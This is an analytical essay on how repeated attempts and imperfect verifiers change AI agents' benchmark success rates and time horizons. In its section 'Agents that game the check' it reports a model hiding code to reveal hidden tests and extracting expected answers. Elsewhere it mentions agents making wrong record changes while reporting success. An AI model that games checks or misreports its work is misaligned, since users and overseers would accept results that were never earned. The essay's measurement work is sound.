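With eight attempts, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time becomes 3.6 times as long. For tasks of any one difficulty, it becomes $11^{1/2}$, or 3.3, times as long. This factor is the same for easy and hard tasks, so the average curve moves by nearly the same amount. It moves slightly more because the curve for eight attempts has a different shape. The gain depends almost entirely on the task-level slope. If Moss's spread shrank to a factor of 3.1, the gain would still be about 3.5, although the gain that the fitted curve suggests would fall from 12 to 7 or 8.

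The table repeats the calculation for other task-level slopes, always with Moss's spread of 4.7. Readers can compare the third column with METR's results and the fourth with METR's description of GPT-5.

| Task-level slope | Slope of the fitted curve | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | Tasks at the 50% horizon that fail six times out of six | Gain suggested by the fitted curve | Actual gain from eight attempts |
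|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 6.9 | 13% | 26 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 | 5.1 | 20% | 15 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 4.5 | 25% | 12 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 4.0 | 32% | 10 | 2.4 |

Kwa and colleagues found 50% horizons 4 to 6 times as long as the 80% horizons, which fits slopes from 1.5 to 3 but not a slope of 1. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and a slope of 3 comes closest to predicting that. On this evidence, eight attempts would make GPT-5's horizon two to four times as long. This estimate could be far off because it rests on a handful of tasks and on Moss's disputed spread. But a 12-fold gain would need a slope of 1, and GPT-5 would then fail all six attempts on only about one in eight tasks near its horizon, compared with the third observed.

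Moss's spread describes difficulty that all models share. Each model also has its own strengths and weaknesses, so Nguyen and Fithian had to add a separate correlation between a model's runs on the same task. This extra variation makes repeated failure more likely than shared difficulty alone would.

### What makes a failure recur

Sometimes the agent lacks a skill that the task requires. More attempts then help little, but a better model can raise the success rate sharply. In its March note, METR compared two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on its public tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at a machine-learning research task that Opus 4.5 had always failed. On another task, the success rate rose from 0% to 83%, and on a third, both models failed every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the models on any of these tasks.

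Trying a different model of similar strength can also help. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involved repairing software security flaws. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 198 of them at least once. Muse Wonder and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each solved slightly fewer, but the three together solved 226, including 28 of the 52 that Opus 5.5 never solved. Opus 5.5 also solved 33 tasks that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never solved, while Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did. Some of these differences are due to luck, since a task with a 10% chance of success fails four times in a row about two thirds of the time. Models also tend to succeed on the same tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete.

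An agent may also fail repeatedly because it misreads an ambiguous request the same way each time. Each result will look competent but won't be what the user wanted. The easiest fix is a clearer prompt. A different model may read the request correctly, but it may just as easily make the same mistake.

Bad habits are a related problem. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and attributed half of them to giving up too early. In 31 failed runs of the older GPT-4, the most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed, which accounted for 12 runs, compared with only 2 of o1's. Telling the agent to keep going might prevent some early exits, but here too the larger change came with a new model.

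Changing the agent around a model may do little for the hardest tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding model that failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Modified versions of the agent then made eight more runs at each of these 83 tasks, and 10 of the 664 runs succeeded, solving seven tasks. The paper attributes these successes to chance, because an unmodified agent would also have had some. In 93% of the failed runs, the agent submitted a patch that failed the tests, and only 0.4% ran out of time.

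If a broken test rejects correct work, it will do so on every attempt until someone repairs it, and changing the prompt or the model won't help. METR noted in January that if 2% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%. Benchmarks with such tasks understate how useful retries are, because a user with a working test, or no need for one, could accept the work that the broken test rejected.

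Limits on memory and budget affect long tasks most. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once (its context window), and evaluators cap the tokens or time a run may use. A task that exceeds either limit on one attempt will probably exceed it on the next. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a set of tasks built from scientific software, an agent running the Qwen model exhausted its budget in 37% of its attempts. Claude Haiku never did, but three quarters of its attempts ended no better than the starting point. A larger budget might help some of Qwen's attempts succeed, but more time would probably not have helped Haiku, which failed in under eight minutes on average. A larger context window or a scaffold that summarises earlier work can remove the memory limit. A new prompt helps only if it leads the agent to a shorter route.

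Training may make a model's attempts more alike. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which makes successful answers more probable and failed ones less so. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, trained two models on 25,000 programming problems and found that putting more weight on successes quickly narrowed the range of what a model would try, because correct solutions resemble one another. A narrower range could lead a model to repeat the same mistake, and different prompts or a second model could widen it. However, entropy, their measure of variety, did not correlate with pass@100 in their experiments, so a model can choose its words more randomly without becoming more likely to find a solution.

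## What repeated runs of agents show on short and long tasks

Testing these models requires running the same agent on the same tasks several times and counting the successes. A few groups have done this, with 3 to 20 runs per task. Results from so few runs are easy to misread.

### What a few runs can establish

The unbiased estimate of pass@k is the share of groups of $k$ runs that include a success. For an agent that succeeds in $C$ of its $N$ runs at a task, it is

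$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}$$

The formula works only for $k$ up to $N$, so estimating pass@8 from six runs per task requires a model to extrapolate. At $k = N$, all the runs form a single group, so a task's pass@k estimate is 1 if any run succeeded and 0 otherwise. With 20 runs per task, a benchmark's pass@20 is therefore the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once, and its pass^20 is the share that it solved every time.

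These estimates are sound when averaged over many tasks, but unreliable for any single task. If every run of a task failed, the estimate is 0 for every $k$. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual estimate of its standard error is then also 0, although the agent may have some chance of success. The next table gives the chance that an agent with a 10% success probability fails every run. The last column gives the success probability at which every run would fail 5% of the time.

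| Runs, all failed | Chance of this at a success probability of 10% | Success probability that is still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | up to 63% |
| 5 | 59% | up to 45% |
| 6 | 53% | up to 39% |
| 10 | 35% | up to 26% |
| 20 | 12% | up to 14% |

The share of tasks that an agent never solved is thus an upper estimate of the share it cannot solve, and the share it always solved is an upper estimate of the share it can solve reliably.

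Extra runs also can't replace extra tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent that attempted 20 tasks 20 times each. The standard error of the average success rate was 2.5 percentage points when they treated the 400 outcomes as independent, and 7.3 points when they accounted for outcomes clustering by task. More runs would measure the agent's success on those 20 tasks more precisely, but wouldn't show whether another 20 tasks would give the same result.

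### Office tasks with 20 runs each

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks from five kinds of business. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses software tools to change records, for example to refund part of an order, move a hotel booking or give someone access to an application. The tasks need about four to nine actions on average, depending on the business. The paper doesn't report how long they take people, but most would probably take minutes.

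After each run, a program checks the database. The run fails if a required change is missing or the agent made one it shouldn't have. The database then returns to its starting state. The simulated user's wording varies between runs, so results differ because of the conversation as well as the agent's behavior.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1 of the 14 models the group tested as released, at 66.5%. It solved 47.5% of the tasks, about 241, in all 20 runs. Kimi-K3, the strongest open-weight model, had a pass@1 of 57.4% but a pass^20 of only 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, had a pass@1 of 51.7% and a pass^20 of 10.9%, but its pass@20 was 89.4%. It succeeded in all 20 runs on about 55 tasks, failed all 20 on about 54, and had mixed results on the other 400 or so.

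Li and colleagues highlight these three models. For the others, their table gives pass@1 with a standard error across tasks, which is enough to calculate how much a second attempt would add. Squaring the standard error and multiplying by 507 gives the variance of the pass rates on individual tasks. Part of that variance comes from having only 20 runs per task. Subtracting that part leaves $\operatorname{Var}(P)$, the variance in the agent's true success probabilities. Pass@2 and the correlation between attempts then follow from the formulas given earlier. The last three columns show the results.

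| Model | Pass@1 | Correlation between attempts | Pass@2 | Pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 0.82 | 70% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 0.57 | 75% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 0.57 | 72% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 0.58 | 69% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 0.85 | 62% | 55% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 0.47 | 70% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 0.47 | 65% | 38% |

The ranking depends on how many attempts the user allows and how many must succeed. Opus 5 leads on a single attempt, but GPT-5.4 overtakes it when one success in two attempts is enough. GPT-6 Astra beats Qwen3.8-27B by almost seven points on a single attempt but trails it by three when one success in two is enough. If both attempts must succeed, Astra moves up to third place. Gaps of two or three points could be due to chance, but the difference between correlations of 0.47 and 0.85 is too large for that.

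Estimating pass@20 requires an assumption about the spread of difficulty as well as the average and the correlation. A beta distribution with Qwen's average and correlation predicts that the model never solves 10% of the tasks and always solves 12%, both within about a point of the published results. The same method puts Kimi-K3's pass@20 at about 93% and Opus 5's at about 79%, so Opus 5 would have the lowest pass@20 of the three models despite having the highest pass@1. The Opus 5 estimate is less certain, because the method also predicts that the model always solves 52% of the tasks, more than the published 47.5%.

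It is unclear why Opus 5 and Astra fail so consistently. Li and colleagues sorted failed runs by their visible symptoms, and for both models over 96% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or a failed lookup that the agent didn't recover from. The average across all models was 80%. An obstacle built into the task could explain the high correlations, since it would stop an agent every time, but the symptoms don't establish the cause. The group ran the commercial models at medium reasoning effort with a cap on response length, so the order of the models might change at other settings.

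Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B further by reinforcement learning on similar tasks, which raised its pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found that the difference between the two versions was no longer statistically significant at pass@5 and had almost vanished at pass@20. The trained version had a higher observed pass rate on 291 tasks and a lower one on 126. Both versions failed all 20 runs on 35 tasks. The original version failed all 20 runs on about 54 tasks, so the trained version must have solved about 19 of these at least once, while failing every run on roughly as many tasks that the original had solved at least once. Training mostly made the model more consistent on tasks that it could already do.

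Retries work better in the benchmark than they would in a real company, because the benchmark undoes whatever a failed run did to the database. On average, in 10% of failures the agent made an incorrect change to a record, sometimes while reporting success. In a real company, somebody would have to notice and repair the mistake before a second attempt could start from the same place as the first.

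### How much whole scores move between runs

A benchmark score can stay almost the same between runs while many individual outcomes change. By the calculation above, if Qwen3.8-27B ran all 507 Thinkingbox tasks twice, its two scores would typically differ by about two percentage points. But around 135 tasks would have a different outcome the second time, with the new successes and new failures nearly cancelling out. For Opus 5, about 40 outcomes would change. A second attempt helps on the tasks that fail the first time and succeed the second, which in expectation are half of the tasks that change.

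In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much results on coding tasks vary between runs, using ten runs on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. According to Milletarì and Kundu, the study showed that small published improvements can be about as large as the noise between runs. A rough calculation is consistent with this. Suppose a coding agent averages 50%, and its attempts at the same problem have a correlation of 0.75, in the middle of the range that Srinivasan and colleagues found. Two complete runs would then differ by more than three points about one time in twenty. On average, about 62 of the 500 problems would be solved in one run but not the other.

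Many benchmark results come from a single run per task, so they don't measure how success rates change with repeated attempts. Two agents with the same score could benefit very differently from a retry, as Astra and Kimi-K3 do.

### Tasks of five minutes to two hours and more

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran agents repeatedly on tasks of different lengths in *Beyond pass@1*. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and divided them equally into four groups by the estimated time a person would need. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. The table gives pass@1 with the simpler scaffold, averaged across the ten models and for three of them individually.

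| Human task length | Mean of ten models | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen3 30B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76% | 93% | 76% | 25% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 60% | 93% | 48% | 9% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 51% | 85% | 22% | 2% |
| 2 hours or more | 52% | 80% | 34% | 8% |

Success falls as tasks get longer, but not smoothly. The average share of subtasks completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. This is partly because the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of the work some of these tasks require of an agent. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls.

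Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than it would if every step had the same independent chance of failing. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks. At that rate, it should succeed on 33% of tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22% of the tasks in the 30-minute group. Measured in human time, however, those tasks are at least six times as long as the shortest ones. At six times the length, the same formula gives 19%, slightly below the observed 22%, so the conclusion depends on how one converts a task into steps.

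Khanal and colleagues ran each task three times, so they could have reported pass@3 and pass^3 for each task length, but they tabulated neither. They measured variability with a "variance amplification factor", the variance of success rates on the two longer groups of tasks divided by the variance on the two shorter ones. The four strongest models scored between 2.37 and 2.60, and the rest scored 1.26 or less. They describe this as duration amplifying run-to-run variability.

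The paper's definition, however, compares success rates across tasks. An agent that always solved 80% of the long tasks and never solved the other 20% would have a high factor even though its results never varied between runs. The factor also changes whenever the average success rate does, because a rate near 50% leaves the most room for variation. For DeepSeek V3, whose average fell from 93% to 83%, the change in the average alone would produce a factor of about 2.2, compared with the paper's 2.49. For Qwen3 32B, both numbers are 1.26. For all ten models, the value implied by the averages lies inside the paper's 95% confidence interval. The factor is therefore not evidence that attempts at long tasks are more alike or less alike than attempts at short ones.

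Other features of the design limit what we can learn from it about retries. Every run had a cap of 120,000 input tokens and a maximum number of steps, which makes failures on long tasks more likely to recur. The main table's percentages are all multiples of 1/99, which suggests that the group counted one outcome for each of the 99 tasks instead of all three runs. A second table, for the same models and scaffold, gives values that differ from the main table's by up to about five points.

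Khanal and colleagues also mislabel a result from the retail part of τ-bench, writing that GPT-4o scored 61% on pass@1 and 25% on pass@8. Pass@8 can't be lower than pass@1, because the first attempt is one of the eight. The 25% must be pass^8, which also fits their remark that the chance of at least one failure is near 75%. That score is further evidence that failures cluster, because if every task had a 61% chance of success, all eight attempts would succeed only 2% of the time.

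### Tasks that take people weeks

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on much longer tasks in *SWE-Marathon*. Each of the 20 tasks would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. One is to rewrite the Kubernetes server-management system in a different programming language, and another is to build a working copy of the chat program Slack. The group ran each of 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on every task, 1,300 runs in all, with a limit of 2 to 10 hours per run. Every combination had a pass@1 below 30%.

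Desai and colleagues report no pass@5, so their results don't show how often a repeated run solved a task that an earlier run had failed. For example, an agent that succeeded in 30 of its 100 runs might have solved six tasks five times each and the other 14 never, in which case the four extra attempts at each task solved no additional tasks. Or it might have solved all 20 tasks at least once.

The paper reports repeated runs on one task, converting a robot-control model from one machine-learning framework to another and making it faster. In a separate experiment on this task, Claude Opus 4.7 failed all ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in one of ten. GPT-5.5 succeeded eight times, though the paper doesn't state clearly how many runs it had. Gemini's one success in ten gives an estimated pass@5 of 50%, since half of all possible groups of five runs include the success. Although Opus failed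 every run, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. Using GPT-5.5 instead of Opus probably helped far more on this task than giving Opus a few more attempts would have.

The small number of tasks also makes the main scores less certain than the paper's error bars show. Those error bars treat every run as independent, which gives a standard error of 4.6 points for 100 runs at a 30% success rate. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of about 0.7, as results on coding problems suggest, the standard error is closer to nine points when the 20 tasks are treated as a sample of long software projects. Most gaps between the leading agents could then be due to chance.

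All-or-nothing grading probably increases the number of failures that a small change could have turned into successes. In one run, an agent building a C compiler submitted its work after passing 778 of 780 visible tests, and the run counted as a failure. Desai and colleagues analysed a sample of 526 failed runs and found that 42% ended with code that didn't work and 31% ran out of time. Retrying with the same time limit is a poor remedy for running out of time, though a lucky early decision may save hours.

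The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published results for another long task, a simulated attack on a computer network in 32 steps. Agents completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in later testing. These counts give an estimated pass@3 of 71% and 97% respectively. With so few attempts, the earlier result is consistent with a success probability from 7% to 65%, and the later one with 26% to 88%. Agents sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so a second attempt had a real chance of helping, though one task can't show how often that is true of others.

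### Does the gain grow with task length?

Nobody appears to have published a curve of pass@k against human task length, either from new experiments or from METR's public run data. The closest substitute is to compare how strongly repeated attempts at the same task correlate in different studies. The correlation was 0.47 to 0.85 on Thinkingbox's short office tasks and 0.71 to 0.82 on coding problems, and METR's description of GPT-5 implies about 0.67 for tasks of around two hours. No estimate exists for tasks of a week or more. These figures show no trend with task length, but they come from different agents and different kinds of work, so they are weak evidence that length doesn't affect the correlation.

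Retries could help more or less on long tasks than on short ones. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a careless error or an unlucky choice, which a retry can correct. But a longer task is also more likely to include something the agent can't do at all, or to exceed the agent's budget on every attempt.

The gain from a second attempt would change with task length even if the correlation between attempts did not. By the earlier formula for pass@2, a second attempt adds most when a single attempt succeeds half the time. With the pass@1 figures from Khanal and colleagues and an assumed correlation of 2/3 at every length, a second attempt would add about 2 percentage points for DeepSeek V3 on the shortest tasks and 5 on the longest. For Llama 3.1 8B, it would add 6 points on the shortest tasks but only 2 to 3 on the longest, because the model rarely solves long tasks in any attempt.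 Each agent gains more from a retry as tasks approach its 50% horizon and less as they go far beyond it.

Measured as a ratio, the gain keeps growing as tasks get longer. Under the same assumption, pass@2 for Llama 3.1 8B would be 1.25 times its pass@1 on the shortest tasks and 1.31 times on the longest. But a user with one long task to finish cares about the gain in percentage points, which is small for a second attempt from a weak agent.

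METR's public data would allow a direct test of whether the correlation rises or falls with task length for the same agent, which none of the published comparisons can show. The data include six or eight runs per task, so anyone could plot pass@6 against human task length for each model without extrapolating. The curve would be noisy above a few hours, where METR's older suite had few tasks, and it would include errors in the estimated human times.

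## Choosing among attempts with an imperfect check

How close a user gets to the pass@k upper limit depends on the rule for choosing among attempts and on the verifier that judges them. The verifier can be a test suite, a model or a person, and all three make mistakes.

### Four rules for choosing

The simplest rule is to retry until the verifier accepts an attempt. The verifier only has to return pass or fail, but Huang points out that it has to do so before the next attempt starts. A test suite that runs in a minute is fast enough, while a colleague who replies the next day may not be. If the verifier accepts a wrong attempt, the search ends and the user gets a wrong result that looks right.

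Another rule is to make all the attempts and deliver the one with the highest score. This always delivers something, even if every attempt failed, and each extra wrong attempt is another chance for a wrong result to score highest. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model used as a judge scored a correct attempt above a wrong one about 78% of the time at best. At that accuracy, if the scores of correct and wrong attempts follow bell curves of the same width, one correct attempt will outscore all seven wrong ones in a group of eight only about 42% of the time.

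Majority vote doesn't require a verifier, but a program must be able to compare the answers, as it can with numbers or names. It works only if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose an agent gives the right answer 40% of the time. If its wrong answers are all different, the right one will usually win. But if it gives the same wrong answer the other 60% of the time, a vote among three runs is right 35% of the time, and a vote among fifteen is right only 21% of the time. Voting doesn't work for most code, because two correct programs may not have a line in common.

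*OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions that agents answer by searching a collection of documents, tested voting with up to four runs each of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Voting was more accurate than the average single run, and the agents least accurate on a single run gained most. The paper suggests that stronger agents already answer more consistently, which leaves less for a vote to correct.

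A language model can also judge attempts by reading the record of what the agent did. If it gives each attempt a whole-number score, many attempts tie. Kwok and colleagues found a 27% tie rate on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They reduced ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, instead of taking the most probable one.

Asking the model to compare two attempts also helps. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, tested this against scoring attempts one at a time, using math word problems with two, four and eight attempts each. As the number of attempts grew, the share of problems with a tie for the highest score rose from 56% to 93%, so scoring recovered less and less of the possible gain. Comparing attempts in pairs recovered 77% to 80% of it throughout.

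Any judge needs some information about which attempts are right, and making more attempts doesn't provide it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has many possible answers, all correct except one, and nothing that reveals which one is wrong. Almost every attempt succeeds, yet a judge can't tell a correct attempt from a wrong one better than chance. Tests, proofs and access to the finished work can supply the missing information.

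### Tasks with a graded score

Some tasks have no right answer, only a score, such as how fast a program runs or how tightly shapes fit into a box. Each extra attempt then has some chance of beating the best one so far. If the score used to choose among attempts is also the score that matters, the highest-scoring attempt is always the best one. METR reported results on RE-Bench, its 2024 suite of open-ended machine-learning research tasks, as the best score over several runs. It has since included tasks from RE-Bench in its time-horizon suite, where each run counts only as a pass or a fail.

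On graded tasks, if an agent makes $k$ independent attempts and then one more, each of the $k+1$ attempts is equally likely to be the best. The best of the first $k$ therefore beats the extra one with odds of $k$ to 1. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the gap between two ratings grows by 400 points for each tenfold increase in the odds of winning. The best of ten attempts therefore rates 400 points above a single attempt, and the best of 100 rates 800 points above it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proves the general result that keeping the best of $k$ independent attempts raises Elo in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used.

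The same paper shows that splitting a token budget into more attempts can also lower scores. On a shape-packing task with a budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions scored 264 Elo points above one long session and 355 points above ten short ones. Ten short sessions give more chances to get lucky, but each has less time to improve its solution.

### Retrying until an imperfect verifier accepts

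For pass-or-fail tasks, we can calculate exactly what a bad verifier costs. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of success on one attempt, $a$ the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the false acceptance rate. Assume for now that every attempt and every verdict is independent. The verifier accepts a correct result with probability $pa$ and a wrong one with probability $(1-p)b$, so it accepts an attempt with probability

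$$A = pa + (1-p)b$$

The agent tries again only if the verifier rejects the attempt. All $k$ attempts end in rejection with probability $(1-A)^k$, so the user gets some result with probability $1-(1-A)^k$. Whichever attempt it came from, the accepted result is correct with probability $pa/A$. The chance of delivering a correct result within $k$ attempts is therefore

$$C_k = \frac{pa}{A}\Big(1 - (1-A)^k\Big)$$

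With a perfect verifier, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and this becomes the formula for pass@k.

An agent that succeeds on 8.3% of its attempts at a task would solve it half the time with eight attempts and a perfect verifier. Suppose the verifier instead accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones. Then $pa$ is 0.075 and $(1-p)b$ is 0.092, so $A$ is about 0.166. With up to eight attempts, the user gets a correct result 34% of the time, a wrong result 42% of the time, and no accepted result 23% of the time. Most accepted results are wrong, even though the verifier judges 90% of attempts correctly, because the agent produces about eleven wrong attempts for every correct one.

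If the agent can't do the task at all, $p$ is 0 and every accepted result is wrong. With one attempt, the verifier accepts a wrong result 10% of the time, and otherwise the user sees that the agent failed. With eight attempts, it accepts a wrong result 57% of the time, so retrying makes the user less likely to find out that the agent failed.

More attempts can't raise $C_k$ above $pa/A$. This limit is one half when $pa = (1-p)b$, which gives

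$$p = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, no number of attempts can move the 50% horizon past the task length at which a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time. On a logistic curve with slope $\beta$, that length is $(a/b)^{1/\beta}$ times the single-attempt horizon, so at a slope of 1 the horizon can grow at most ninefold. With a constant failure rate, it can grow at most 3.3-fold.

The next table shows results for the agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1, using this verifier and up to eight attempts. All entries are calculated, not measured, on the assumption that tasks of the same length are equally hard.

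| Human task length | Correct, perfect verifier | Correct, imperfect verifier | Wrong but accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | over 99.9% | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 2 hours | 99.6% | 90% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 8 hours | 83% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| 22 hours | 50% | 34% | 42% | 23% |
| 40 hours | 32% | 22% | 48% | 30% |
| 200 hours | 7.7% | 5% | 55% | 40% |

The 50% horizon with eight attempts is about 12.5 hours instead of 22, and unlimited attempts would extend it only to 18. The verifier is equally accurate at every task length in this table, so the results it accepts are less likely to be correct on long tasks only because the agent succeeds less often.

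When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, wrong results come mostly from tasks the agent can't do. In the earlier GPT-5 example, with success probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 in equal shares, a single attempt checked by the same verifier gives the user a correct result on 45% of the tasks and a wrong one on 5%. With eight attempts, these figures rise to 63% and 22%, so almost half of the extra results are wrong.

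In Huang's even mix of easy tasks (0.9) and hard ones (0.1), results accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct. A result that this verifier accepts on the first attempt is correct 90% of the time, one accepted on the second 74%, and one accepted on the fourth or later about half the time.

This is a reason for someone with many tasks not to finish one before starting the next. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that a given number of attempts produces the largest number of correct results if one attempts each task once, sets aside those the verifier accepts, and repeats the process with the rest. The proof covers imperfect verifiers as long as $a$ is greater than $b$. If $a$ and $b$ were equal, a rejection would give no information about how hard the task is.

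A second, independent verifier can help more than extra attempts. If both must accept a result, and each accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, $a$ falls to 0.81 but $b$ falls to 0.01. On the task with an 8.3% success probability, eight attempts then give a correct result 41% of the time and an accepted wrong one 6% of the time. Retries make up for the correct work that the verifiers reject. These figures don't hold if both verifiers miss the same errors.

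### Automatic tests and human review

Tests are the usual verifier for code, and human reviewers often disagree with them. In March, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 code changes that five AI models had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell them which changes came from an AI. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the maintainers' approval rates by this figure to allow for disagreement among reviewers.

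Even after scaling, the share of changes that maintainers would accept was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others were too long or ignored the project's standards. The tests rarely rejected valid work. In a small check of changes that had failed the tests, METR found this error on only one of 27 problems.

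These figures give a rough estimate of the false acceptance rate. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems, and after scaling, maintainers would have accepted about 32%. So 24 points of the 68% that weren't good enough still passed the tests, which makes $b$ about 24/68, or 0.35. If $a$ is about 0.95, retrying until the tests pass can't move the 50% horizon past the length at which a single attempt satisfies a maintainer 27% of the time. At a slope of 1, the horizon would grow less than threefold. The gain would be larger for users who don't care about a project's style, because they would count fewer of these changes as wrong.

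METR also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon from both kinds of verdict, and got about 50 minutes using the tests and about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions. Both numbers are imprecise because SWE-bench problems cover a narrow range of lengths. METR doesn't conclude that models are incapable of mergeable work, since the models got only one try without feedback and better prompting might fix many of the faults.

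In an earlier study with larger tasks, METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real problems from two open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to solve each one. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. Fixing the four would have taken a person an estimated 26 minutes each. An agent that passes the tests may therefore save time even if its work isn't finished.

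### Agents that game the check

An agent can also get past a verifier without doing the task. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

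The model's 50% horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these runs. Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

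A user who trusted the tests would measure the 270 hours. The 11.3 hours may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Choosing among attempts makes the problem worse, because someone who runs the agent eight times and keeps a run that passes the tests will keep a cheating run whenever the honest ones fail. METR uses models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. This takes human work and can still miss cheating.

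### How much of the gain selection recovers

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured selection directly on SWE-bench Verified by running GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight times on each of the 500 problems. Model judges, which could not see the benchmark's hidden tests, rejected attempts that looked wrong and then compared the rest in pairs. The table shows this experiment and others from the same paper. "Best attempt" is the success rate with perfect selection, and the last column is the share of the possible gain that the judges recovered.

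| Tasks and model | One attempt | Selected attempt | Best attempt | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B | about 63% | 67.0% | 79.2% | 24% |
| The same attempts, judge can see the repository | about 63% | 69.6% | 79.2% | 40% |
| Hard math problems (MATH, levels 4 and 5) | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 85% |
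| Formal proofs (miniF2F-hard) | 19.5% | 25.0% | 32.3% | 43% |

The two models' best attempts are almost equally good on SWE-bench Verified, but the judges recovered three times as much of the gain for GPT-5.4 nano. In the Qwen rows, the judge compared the same attempts with and without access to the repository (the project's full code), and preferred the correct attempt in 59% of pairs with access and 54% without. The paper also reports cases where a simple rule beat the model judge, and one where using the judge was worse than not selecting at all.

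GPT-5.4 nano's main obstacle was producing a correct attempt, rather than selecting one. In 89% of the problems the system failed to solve, none of the eight attempts was correct, and doubling the number of attempts to 16 raised the ceiling on its success rate only from 79.0% to 79.2%. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found the opposite for agents given a second attempt at customer-service and app-control tasks, whose remaining room for improvement was in choosing the better attempt. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) also found a consistent gap between pass@k and the accuracy of agents' final answers across several kinds of work.

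Letting the verifier run its own checks can improve its choices. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks with five recorded runs each. In 50 tasks every run had passed and in three every run had failed, so the choice mattered in only 36. A model that judged the written record picked a passing run in 24 of the 36. Their system used the same model, but it listed the task's requirements without seeing the agent's account and then tested the finished work against them. It picked a passing run in 30.

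Across all 89 tasks, the first judge scored 74 and the second 80, compared with 86 for a perfect choice. The comparison may favor the second judge, because Sun and colleagues counted a task as solved if a passing run tied for first place with a failing one, even though a user would still have to pick between them. Sun and colleagues also report that their system caught solutions that had gamed the benchmark's tests.

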